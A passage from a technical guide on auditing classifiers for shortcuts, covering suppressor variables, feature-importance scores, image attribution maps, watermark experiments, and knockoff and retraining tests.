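1 − 2·w1 + 2·w1² + w2² + 1.6·w1·w2 = 0.27

The last term, −0.78, comes from the correlation between the features. Shuffling x2 destroys that correlation and removes the term, so the error rises by 0.78. Shuffling x1 removes both that term and −2·w1 = −1.56, which comes from the link between x1 and the target, so the error rises by 0.78 + 1.56 = 2.34. The suppressor, x2, therefore has a third of the importance of x1, the only informative feature.

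### Which scores credit a suppressor

The other scores for this model follow from the same weights:

| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.78 | −0.62 |
| Permutation importance | 2.34 | 0.78 |
| Increase in squared error after setting the weight to zero | 1.12 | 0.39 |
| Interventional SHAP, mean absolute value | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Activation pattern | 1.06 | 0 |

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues show that several other popular methods also credit x2. These include LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case, and counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change that would reverse a prediction. Conditional SHAP still credits x2 because learning x2 after x1 changes the expected output, even though knowing x2 alone does not.

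The methods that give x2 zero importance all use how the features vary together in real data. One plots the model's average output among cases that share each value of x2, which gives a flat line.

In an example from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, a suppressor has more than twice the weight of x1 because of the units used. After standardisation, x1 has the larger weight again (0.62 against 0.35). With more features, a suppressor can rank above informative features for reasons other than units. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, trained linear classifiers on artificial images of 64 pixels. The signal was in the two left-hand corners, and a strong source of noise covered the two upper corners. In the example they show, permutation importance was much higher in the upper right corner, which had only noise,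 than in the lower left, which had signal without the strong noise.

They repeated this on 100 datasets and measured how well each score separated the pixels associated with the label from the rest. Permutation importance and LIME levelled off at an AUC of about 0.6, while the activation pattern's AUC approached 1 when the signal was clear. The images were designed to contain suppressors, so these figures are weak evidence of how the methods perform on ordinary data. Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies by field.

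### The activation pattern

The activation pattern gives each feature its covariance with the model's output:

a_j = Cov(x_j, f(x))

For a linear model, this is the covariance matrix of the features multiplied by the weights. In the Gaussian example, x1 has a variance of 2 (1 from the target and 1 from the noise), x2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The pattern is therefore

- a1 = 2 × 0.781 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 1.06
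- a2 = 0.8 × 0.781 − 1 × 0.625 = 0

(The formula that Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues print gives 0.28 for x1, because it leaves out the variance that comes from the target. The zero for x2 is unaffected.)

The method comes from brain research, where many sensors pick up the same noise. The weights describe how to extract a signal from the sensors, and the pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each one. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* explains that an electrode's weight may reflect noise to filter out as well as relevance to the task, so the researchers look at patterns to check that a signal comes from the part of the brain that controls movement. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses activation patterns to find which brain areas contributed to decoding speech.

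This is a sensible way to locate a signal, but the pattern does not measure reliance. It gives x2 a value of zero, although raising x2 by one unit while holding x1 fixed lowers the output by 0.625. Like conditional SHAP, it can also give a nonzero value to a feature that is not an input to the model. For example, a hospital mark that equalled y throughout the data would have a covariance of 0.78 with the output, even if it were left out of the model.

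The pattern depends only on the model's outputs for the cases in the data. Two models that give the same output for every case therefore have identical patterns, even if one relies on the lungs and the other on the hospital mark. Telling them apart requires changing the inputs.

### What "important" should mean

Haufe and colleagues hold that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is associated with the target. They call this requirement the statistical association property and justify it mainly by how people interpret importance scores. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A clinician who sees that sex influences the diagnosis may conclude that sex affects the risk of disease, when the model uses sex only to correct the marker for this difference. A clinician who knows that sex is unrelated to the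 disease may instead reject a sound model.

Haufe and colleagues also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. When the noise cancels exactly, as in x1 − x2 = s, the output is independent of x2 in real cases. Altering x2 changes the output only if x1 stays fixed, which breaks the relation between them. Interpreting the weights also requires knowing that relation. If x1 and x2 were independent, the same weights would mean the model was combining two separate pieces of evidence.

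On the opposing view, an importance score should describe the model. Chen and colleagues defend it for someone refused a loan, who needs to know how the bank's model reached its decision rather than what predicts default in the population. They consider faithfulness to the model the best choice for most uses of explanation methods, though not for scientific discovery.

Under the logical definition in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), a feature is irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. By this standard x2 is relevant, because in the Gaussian example a case with x1 = 0.5 gets a positive prediction if x2 is 0 and a negative one if x2 is 1.

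*AttributionLab* (2023) tests importance scores on neural networks that the researchers designed by hand, so that they know what each network computes. They didn't rely on trained networks because a trained network may be 100% accurate on a dataset without having learned the true rule behind the labels. For the same reason, an audit can't use the association between the hospital mark and the illness to determine whether this model relies on the mark.

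Requiring an association with the target also wrongly excludes some variables, such as the two coins that determine the target only in combination. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede that looking at features one at a time is not enough. (Their example, the product of two random variables, works if the values are −1 and 1, but not with the 0 and 1 they specify.) They propose a version of Shapley values that assigns zero to a pure suppressor and credits its contribution to the feature whose noise it removes. The method requires a causal diagram, which auditors rarely have.

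Part of the dispute is about a word. *Null importance* (2026) lists five ways in which a feature can be relevant, and in the Gaussian example they give different answers for x2:

| Sense of "relevant" | Does it apply to x2? |
|---|---|
| Associated with the target | No |
| Informative given the other features | Yes |
| Improves predictions | Yes |
| Changes the model's output | Yes |
| Causes the target | No |

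Haufe and colleagues accept that people need different kinds of information. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs, for example, needs to know which ones the model uses, while an auditor also needs to know which ones are associated with the target. Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that the model uses and that are associated with the target, but this would exclude suppressors, some of which deserve attention.

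### When a suppressor is safe

Removing x2 and retraining the model would lower its accuracy from 95.2% to 84.1%. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature salience* that "correcting" a model this way can do harm without removing any shortcut.

But the benefit of x2 depends on the correlation between the two sources of noise. If that correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.4 where the model is used, the original weights give an accuracy of 84.1%, no better than x1 alone. If it falls to zero, accuracy drops to 78.3%, because using x2 now adds noise instead of removing it. If it reverses to −0.8, accuracy drops to 72%.

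A suppressor can therefore meet the formal definition of a spurious feature. With x1 as the core feature, x2 adds information about the target in training but not in deployment if the correlation disappears there. An expert who finds no association between x2 and the target has ruled out a shortcut like the hospital mark, but has not shown that the model will work elsewhere.

If the noise vanishes from both features, x1 equals the target and the model makes no mistakes. Clark and colleagues similarly found that image models trained with watermarks unrelated to the label did about as well on images without them. The model may make mistakes when a change affects only one of the two features, as with a faulty sensor or a new way of recording x2.

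### A blood test after breakfast

Martin and Haufe give a simplified example in which a doctor tests patients for diabetes, but the patients have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Their blood glucose follows

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and U is random variation with a standard deviation of 10. C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and is unrelated to Y.

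One large breakfast affects how a patient's glucose reading should be interpreted, even though it does not affect whether the patient has diabetes. At a reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is 93% if C is 60 and 2% if C is 100. Including C raises the AUC from 0.977 to 0.998.

In a SHAP chart, a large breakfast appears to lower the risk of diabetes. This resembles the asthma effect in the pneumonia data, and an expert would probably object to it just as strongly. But asthma was associated with a lower death rate in that data, whereas diabetes is equally common among people who ate large and small breakfasts.

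The model is sound as long as C records what the patient ate before the test. Suppose another clinic's patients do fast, but the staff fill in C with their usual breakfast. The model then subtracts the effect of a meal they didn't eat. If it reports diabetes whenever the predicted probability exceeds 50%, the share of diabetic patients it detects falls from 94% to 28%. An auditor who had approved C as a harmless correction would have missed this failure.

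The same reasoning applies to sensitive variables. Clark and colleagues argue that a model of reoffending may include race or sex solely to remove their influence from its predictions, and that this may be desirable. A high importance score for race could therefore reflect this correction or the model's use of race as a sign of risk, so developers who claim that the model is only making the correction need to show that the variable has no other role.

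### Separating suppressors from confounded features

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) shows that comparing two kinds of model can reveal something about causes. One kind predicts the target from all the features together, and the other predicts the features from the target. A suppressor matters in the first but not in the second. Clark and colleagues describe a similar check that combines the full model with a separate test of each feature's association with the target. An auditor can use it to sort features as follows:

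| | Model relies on the feature | Model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Associated with the target by itself** | Genuine or confounded | Available but unused |
| **Not associated by itself** | Suppressor, interaction or fitted noise | No role |

The association test should detect curved relationships, which an ordinary correlation can miss. It should also include a confidence interval, because a small dataset may fail to show an association that exists. If the feature is associated with the target, an expert still has to judge whether the link is genuine and will last.

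If the model relies on a feature that has no association of its own with the target, the auditor can retrain the model without it. If held-out accuracy does not fall, the model had probably fitted noise or has other features that can replace it. If accuracy does fall, the auditor can compare the feature with the informative ones separately for each outcome. In the Gaussian example, x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8 among both positive and negative cases. The two coins always differ when the target is 1 and always match when it is 0, which indicates an interaction. In the blood test example, glucose should rise by about 0.4 for each extra unit of carbohydrate, with or without diabetes, and a doctor can confirm that this makes sense.

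Some features both predict the target and help the model interpret other features. In another simulated example by Martin and Haufe, high body mass index is associated with more diabetes, but its Shapley values suggest a lower risk because the model also uses it to interpret blood sugar. A hospital variable could likewise supply the local illness rate and correct for differences between scanners. To separate these effects, the auditor can resample the patients so that every hospital has the same illness rate, then retrain the model with and without the variable. If the variable still improves accuracy on test data resampled in the same way, the model is using it for more than the illness rate.

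The auditor can also monitor a suppressor after deployment, without waiting for outcomes, by tracking its covariance with the model's output. In the Gaussian example, the covariance for x2 is zero in training and becomes −0.62 if the noise correlation disappears. A shift away from the training value means the correction no longer fits or x2 has become associated with the target, and either is a reason to re-examine the model.

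## Image attribution maps that highlight what the model does not use

An attribution map highlights the areas of a picture that matter most to the model. An expert checks whether those areas cover the object or something irrelevant, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. Developers usually score pixels one picture at a time, because the same pixel may show a horse in one photograph and the sky in the next. An auditor can give a table column such as age one score for the whole model because it means the same thing in every case.

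This check assumes that the model relies on whatever the map highlights. In an experiment published in February 2026, five common methods highlighted a conspicuous mark whether or not the model had learned to link it to the answer.

### How pixels get their scores

The simplest score is the gradient:

R_i = |∂f/∂x_i|

Here f is the model's output for one class, such as "horse", and x_i is the brightness of pixel i. The score is the rate at which the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the output. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) computed gradient maps for a network that plays the video game Breakout. The highest scores were around the ball instead of on it, because moving the ball there would have changed the output most.

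Integrated Gradients compares the picture with a baseline b, usually a black image. It turns the baseline into the picture in small steps and averages the gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i at b + t·(x − b), for t from 0 to 1

The scores add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the relevance R_j of neuron j among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

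R_i = sum over j of [ z_ij / (sum over k of z_kj) ] × R_j

The contribution z_ij is typically the activity of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j. The pixel scores at the end of the calculation add up to the output. The variant LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator to keep the division stable, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately.

The last two methods depend on brightness in a way that the gradient does not. An example is a model that takes two pixels as input, f = 2·x1 + 2·x2, and a picture in which x1 is bright (0.9) and x2 is dark (0.1).

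| Score | Bright pixel | Dark pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| LRP | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The model treats the pixels identically, but the bright one gets nine times the score. If the developers instead store the same picture with 0 for white and 1 for black, the model f = 4 − 2·x1 − 2·x2 gives the same output as before, but the sizes of the scores swap, so the dark pixel's score now has size 1.8. The arithmetic of Integrated Gradients is still correct, because a baseline of zeros is now a white image and the dark pixel differs more from it. But a person looking at the map would not know that the ranking depends on how the file stores colours.

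### The watermark in the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network first trained on a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the local patterns in a picture and passes the summary to a linear model. They were about equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with the object above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the classifier.

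The LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the classifier they highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, which contained a photographer's copyright tag. About 20% of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture, and the classifier no longer recognised a horse. It also classified a picture of a sports car on a meadow as a horse once they added the tag. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output or its map.

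The maps also suggested that the classifier recognised boats by the water beneath them. Given a picture of a shipwreck on land, it predicted an aeroplane.

In the horse example, the attribution maps and the edits are separate pieces of evidence, and only the edits tested whether changing the tag changed the output. The study also did not include a classifier for which the tag was harmless, so it could not show whether the map would have looked different in that case. Yet many people take the example as proof that attribution maps reveal shortcuts.

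### The same test with harmless watermarks

Clark and colleagues supplied that comparison in 2026. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection, adding a pale, translucent logo as the watermark:

- in the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had it
- in the balanced version, half of each had it
- in the third version, no picture had it

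They trained 25 convolutional neural networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested every network on all three versions. Predicting from the presence of a watermark alone gives an AUC of 0.80 in the confounded version and 0.50 in the other two.

| Trained on | AUC on confounded pictures | AUC on balanced pictures | AUC without watermarks |
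|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded pictures clearly used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped predicting the answer.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps by five methods. These were Integrated Gradients, the two kinds of LRP, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients), and Deconvolution (which passes the output back through the network and keeps only positive signals). They scored each map by dividing the average absolute importance of the watermark pixels by that of all pixels in the picture. A score of 1 means the map gives the watermark area no special emphasis.

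For comparison, they also scored two "maps" that do not involve a model at all. One was the output of a simple edge-detection filter, and the other was the picture itself. These are the average scores for pictures with a watermark:

| Map | Trained on confounded | Trained on balanced | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
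| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter (no model) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| The picture itself (no model) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2 for every method and training set. All five methods therefore highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network, most strongly for the networks trained without it. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

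Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the scores (R²), depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on the confounded or the balanced data explained only 2% to 3%. Including the networks trained without watermarks raises the share explained by training data to between 8% and 31%, but this does not help an auditor, because those networks have no watermark shortcut and still produced the highest scores.

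The figure of 2% to 3% makes the maps look slightly worse than they are, because it pools pictures with and without a watermark, and the large gap between the two groups makes any other effect look small. Judging by the published means and standard errors, the choice between confounded and balanced training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation among watermarked pictures alone. Even so, an auditor usually has only one model, and a score of 1.8 means little without knowing that a network without the shortcut would have scored 1.7.

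### Brightness and colour encoding

To find out what drives the scores, Clark and colleagues retrained the networks with reversed colour values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures look the same, and the networks performed about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the area's importance instead of raising it, even for the networks that relied on the watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. The two-pixel example shows the same reversal. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance, which suggests that they respond more to its sharp edges than to its brightness.

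In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures. The task was to separate 15,000 pictures of animals from 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version had an AUC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 on pictures whose lightness was unrelated to the class.

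The maps divided importance among hue, lightness and saturation. Four of the methods gave lightness more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of what the network had learned. Deconvolution instead gave lightness slightly more importance in both brightened and darkened pictures, but only for the networks that had learned the shortcut, as an auditor would want. It did not do this in the watermark experiment, so it is not a safe choice either.

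### What remains of the 2019 result

The conclusion that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the copyright tag still stands, because it rests on the edits to the images. The experiments with cats and dogs undermine the inference that a model uses the tag because the map highlights it. In 2019, the map was useful mainly for drawing attention to the corner of the picture, which an edge filter might also have done.

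The new result may not hold for every map. Clark and colleagues tested one design of convolutional network with the default settings of each method. Their watermark was up to 80% opaque and its lines covered 12% of the picture, so it was hard to overlook. They also discarded the signs of the scores, which the 2019 maps kept. With signs, evidence that consistently favours "dog" might look different from evidence both for and against it. In a counterexample from the 2019 study, the deep network's LRP-αβ map did not respond to the tag. The difference might arise because the tag occupied only a corner, or because that network had learned from far more pictures.

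A watermark can also affect a model's output without being a shortcut the model has learned. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half had a watermark, so the unfamiliar logo did disturb their output, and a map that highlights it may be correct. The balanced networks may have used the watermark as a suppressor, to subtract it from the picture of the animal underneath. In both cases, an expert who saw the map would probably diagnose a shortcut that the model had not learned.

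### Comparing three models with OSCAR

One way to avoid judging a map by eye is to compare it with maps from models whose training is known. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, do this with a method called OSCAR. It tests whether a network uses a particular attribute, such as the patient's sex, and needs three networks:

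- the network under audit
- a reference network, trained for the same task on data in which the attribute is unrelated to the target
- a network trained to predict the attribute itself

The auditor computes a map from each network for every test picture, divides the maps into regions and ranks the regions by average importance. The median rank of each region over all the pictures gives one ranking per network. The auditor then uses linear regression to remove from the audited and attribute networks' rankings whatever the reference ranking predicts, and correlates what is left. A high partial correlation means that the audited and attribute networks share a focus on certain regions that the task alone does not explain.

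This design should also remove much of the problem that Clark and colleagues found. All three networks see the same test pictures, so a bright patch that is marked as important in every map would also be part of the reference ranking. Achara and colleagues did not test this directly. Their default maps come from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the responses of a network's last convolutional layer. Clark and colleagues did not include Grad-CAM.

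In one experiment, networks learned to recognise blond hair from photographs in which only 25 of the 5,000 blond people were men and only 25 of the 5,000 non-blond people were women. The partial correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the network and the regions. With sex again as the attribute, the partial correlation was 0.76 to 0.92 for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. As the researchers added more of the rare combinations to the training data, the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the hair photographs.

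A common alternative, which tests whether a simple classifier can predict the attribute from the network's internal features, did much worse. For one face network, the classifier's AUC fell only from 0.98 with 25 pictures of each rare combination to 0.97 with balanced data, even though balancing the data removed the shortcut.

Achara and colleagues also used the results to reduce the influence of the suspect regions without retraining. For one face network, accuracy in the worst-performing of the four groups rose from 21% to 75%, while shuffled versions of the same map left it at 21% on average. A second face network improved less, from 17% to 38%. For the X-rays, one network improved by about four points and the other got slightly worse.

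The reported significance tests deserve less weight than the correlations because they shuffle the regions as if each were independent. Some analyses used 256 regions, but the last layer of ResNet50, one of the networks tested, divides a picture of this size into only 49 cells, so neighbouring regions contain largely the same information.

OSCAR also requires someone to name the attribute and label it in the training pictures, and enough rare cases to train a reference network. The pictures must line up so that a given region always shows the same part of the face or chest. OSCAR would not have found the copyright tag in the horse pictures, because nobody knew to label it.

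### Removing patches from a vision transformer

Another option is to remove part of the picture and measure the change in the output, which tests reliance more directly than a gradient does. The usual way is to paint over the area, but a convolutional network may react to the paint. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, avoid this by using a type of network that splits a picture into patches, called tokens, and accepts any number of them. They delete one of the 196 patches at a time:

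Δ_k = confidence in the correct class with all patches − confidence without patch k

They then compare the patches inside a hand-drawn box around the object with those outside it. Their preferred score is the largest Δ outside the box divided by the largest Δ inside. A value above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

Kang and colleagues applied this to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using three networks with the same design but different training. On the 26,317 pictures that all three classified correctly, the average score was 0.64 for the network trained on labels. For the two networks first trained on unlabelled pictures, it was 0.35 with the DINO method and 0.68 with MAE. In some pictures, the influential patches covered a watermark. In mammograms, some influential patches lay in chest fat outside the breast.

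High scores often had a more ordinary explanation. The class "space bar" averaged 4.99 for the first network, but its pictures look almost the same as those of the class "typewriter keyboard", and the box covers only one key. Ping-pong balls also scored high, partly because the ball can be smaller than a patch, so the network has to rely on the players and the table.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the scores against known shortcuts, but they compared the scores with a second test, which adds noise either to the object or to its surroundings. On 4,375 pictures, the two tests agreed 60% to 80% of the time on whether the score was above 1. This is weaker support than it sounds, because two unrelated tests that each put 80% of pictures below 1 would agree 68% of the time. Scores based on Grad-CAM correlated at only −0.01 to 0.33 with those based on deletion. This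 is a reason for caution about OSCAR's default maps, although OSCAR's main experiments used convolutional networks.

Deleting one patch at a time can understate how much the model relies on a large watermark, because the model can still use the rest of it. Shuffling one of several duplicate columns has the same weakness. Deleting the whole watermark at once would avoid this, but the auditor must first know where it is. The method also relies on the box to separate relevant from irrelevant areas, so it would count a shortcut inside the box, such as a chest tube that crosses the lungs, as part of the object.

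## Tests that confirm or clear a flagged variable

After tracing a flagged value to its source, the auditor still needs more than one test to determine whether the model relies on the feature and whether that reliance will cause errors where people use the model.

The two-hospital example can show what each test would find, but its model needs something genuine to learn as well. Suppose a shadow on the X-ray appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of well ones at both hospitals, and the model combines the shadow with the hospital correctly. It then predicts these risks of illness:

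| | Shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 63% | 10% |
| Hospital B | 17% | 1% |

Its AUC for all 1,000 patients is 0.875. A model that uses only the shadow scores 0.80.

### Changing only the suspect feature

The most direct test needs only the trained model and a set of cases. The auditor changes the suspect feature, leaves everything else alone and counts how many predictions change. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) turns this count into a "spurious score". The test adds the feature to cases that lack it and that the model does not assign to the class linked to that feature. The score is the share of these cases that the model then assigns to that class.

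To build models with known shortcuts, researchers altered the training images. In one version, they pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag. They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. These limits suit an experiment with models built to score at one extreme or the other, but an audited model may score in between.

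The score also depends on the cut-off for a positive prediction. In the two-hospital example, the signal is coming from hospital A and the suspect class is "ill". With a cut-off of 50%, the model classes nobody at hospital B as ill. Recording all 600 of B's patients as coming from A moves the 138 with a shadow into the "ill" class, for a score of 23%. With a cut-off of 15%, those 138 already count as ill and the other 462 rise only from 1% to 10%, so the score is zero. With a cut-off of 9%, the same rise moves all 462 into the "ill" class, so the score is 100%. It therefore makes sense to also report the average change in predicted risk, which is 17 percentage points here.

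With images, the hard part is adding the signal without changing anything else. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) mentions one solution. Investigators suspected that a skin-cancer system approved for use in Europe was reacting to surgeons' ink, so they compared its outputs before and after someone marked the patient's skin. The outputs showed that the system relied partly on the ink.

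An unfamiliar mark can disturb any model, as it did the networks that Clark and colleagues trained without watermarks, so a changed output does not prove that the model has learned a shortcut. The auditor can add an unrelated mark of similar size for comparison. An unchanged output can also mislead if the model can use a duplicate of the variable, as with the three bytes in the VPN recordings, so the auditor should change all known duplicates together.

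### Comparing the feature with useless ones

A feature may rank high by chance, especially if the dataset is small or has many columns. One way to check is to add features that are useless by construction and see how high they rank.

Kursa and Rudnicki (2010), in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, describe a widely used version:

1. Copy every feature and shuffle each copy's values among the cases, which removes its link to the target.
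2. Train a random forest on the real and shuffled features together, and compute their permutation importance.
3. Record a "hit" for each real feature that scores higher than the best shuffled copy.
4. Repeat with new shuffles. Confirm the features that score significantly above the best copy, and drop those that score significantly below it.

On an ozone dataset, the software confirmed nine of 12 features and rejected three after training 48 forests. One of the rejected features had beaten the best shuffled copy in six of those forests, so a single forest could have given the wrong answer.

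Comparing a patient ID column with a shuffled copy of itself is a good check. Both columns have the same number of possible split points, which inflates the impurity scores of both equally. If the real column scores no higher than the copy, its high rank was probably an artefact of its many split points.

*Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) points out that this method, like permutation importance, breaks the links between the shuffled copies and the other features. A column that is merely correlated with a real predictor can therefore beat its copy. The auditor can shuffle columns that belong together as a block, as *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) does in a study of criteria for funding researchers.

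Knockoffs, unlike shuffled copies, keep the correlations between features. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) requires them to have two properties. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must carry no information about the target beyond what the real features provide. Building the knockoffs without using the target guarantees the second property.

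The analyst fits a model to the real features and the knockoffs together, then calculates

W_j = importance of feature j − importance of its knockoff

If feature j tells us nothing about the target that the other features don't, W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive values are due to chance. To keep the false discovery rate (the expected share of useless features among those selected) below a chosen level q, the analyst selects every feature with W_j ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

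(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

For example, if 12 features have W ≥ 2 and none has W ≤ −2, the ratio is 1/12, or 0.083, which is low enough for q = 0.1. If one feature had W ≤ −2, the ratio would be 2/12, or 0.167, and the threshold would have to be higher.

The guarantee holds for any relationship between the features and the target, and for any number of cases. But it assumes that the cases are independent, which rules out several scans of the same patient, and that the analyst knows the joint distribution of the features. Candès and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable in genetics, or when there is plenty of unlabeled data. It is harder to defend for hospital records. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) proves that approximate knockoffs can control the false discovery rate, but only asymptotically and under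 further conditions. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey, lists the effect of assuming the wrong distribution as an open question.

Two other limits matter more in an audit. The numerator of the ratio is at least 1, so with q = 0.1 the method selects either no features or at least ten, which means it can't test a single flagged variable on its own. It also treats a feature as useless if the other features make it redundant. If the ward code identifies the hospital, neither column adds anything to the other, and the method may select neither even though a model relies on one of them.

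A newer method gives a separate result for each feature and works with a model that someone has already trained. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, proceed as follows:

1. Predict the suspect feature from the other features, and then again from the other features plus the target.
2. Make two replacement columns, each from one set of predictions with its own prediction errors shuffled and added back.
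3. Run the trained model with each replacement and compare its losses case by case.

If the feature adds no information about the target, knowing the target does not help to predict the feature, and the two replacements are interchangeable. If it does add information, the second replacement is closer to the real values, and the model's loss tends to be lower. The test produces a p-value, and a small one also implies that the model uses the feature, since otherwise neither replacement could affect the loss. The proof that the p-values are valid assumes that the predictions in the first step are the true averages. For predictions estimated from data, Reyero Lobo and colleagues offer supporting theory, part of which is a conjecture.

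These methods can all show that a high rank was due to chance, but they cannot identify a shortcut. In the two-hospital example, shuffling the hospital variable lowers the AUC by about 0.075, while shuffling a useless copy changes almost nothing. The hospital variable therefore passes the test easily, as would any shortcut that predicts well.

### Retraining without the feature

Another test is to remove the feature, retrain the model in the same way and compare the two models on held-out data. In the example, the AUC falls from 0.875 to 0.80 without the hospital, so the hospital contributed to the score.

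If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is ambiguous. Kursa and Rudnicki note that a drop in accuracy is sufficient, but not necessary, for calling a feature important. For example, if the data also contain a ward code that reveals the hospital, the retrained model can use that code instead and keep its AUC of 0.875 while still relying on the hospital. Because the test compares two models, it also provides little information about how the original one used the feature.

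The usual t-test is invalid when a feature is useless, because the variance of the estimated difference in performance shrinks towards zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe one remedy, fitting the second model on separate data, but it makes real effects much harder to detect.

The auditor should therefore also test whether the remaining features can reconstruct the removed one, by training a model to predict it from them and measuring the model's performance on held-out cases. The test should compare only patients with the same outcome. In the example, 38% of hospital A's patients have a shadow and 23% of hospital B's do, because A has more ill patients. The shadow therefore predicts the hospital with an AUC of 0.575 across all patients, but 0.5, no better than chance, among the well or the ill alone. Perlich and colleagues took this precaution in the KDD Cup when they predicted the ID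 range from spots that were not cancerous.

A high score shows that a proxy is available, but the model may not use it, as Achara and colleagues found with a face network after balanced training. The next step is therefore to check whether the model's output still varies with the suspect feature.

### Testing where the link is broken

The tests described so far use data in which the suspect feature still predicts the target. An auditor can learn more from cases where it does not, and there are three common ways to find them.

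The simplest test is to score the model within one site. All the patients there share a hospital, so the model can't use it to rank them, and the AUC is 0.80. A lower score within a site might only mean that its patients are harder to diagnose. Zech and colleagues addressed this by comparing their pooled network with networks trained at each hospital alone, which did about as well at their own hospitals.

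A second option is to even out the illness rates by weighting patients, without discarding anyone. To give both hospitals a rate of 15%, the auditor would count each ill patient at A as half a patient and each ill patient at B as three. The model that uses the hospital then has an AUC of 0.80, no better than the model without it. But 30 people now supply 60% of the weight among ill patients, so the result is much less certain than a test on 1,000 patients suggests.

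This check also reduces accuracy when the variable is a legitimate predictor, because it breaks a useful link. The drop measures how much of the score depended on the link, but whether the link will break in practice depends on where people use the model.

Testing at a new site comes closest to answering that question, but sites differ in many ways at once. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) tested five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. All five did poorly on the one dataset that none had been trained on. That dataset included more varied skin tones and rare diseases, and the researchers could not tell whether these or some other difference caused the drop.

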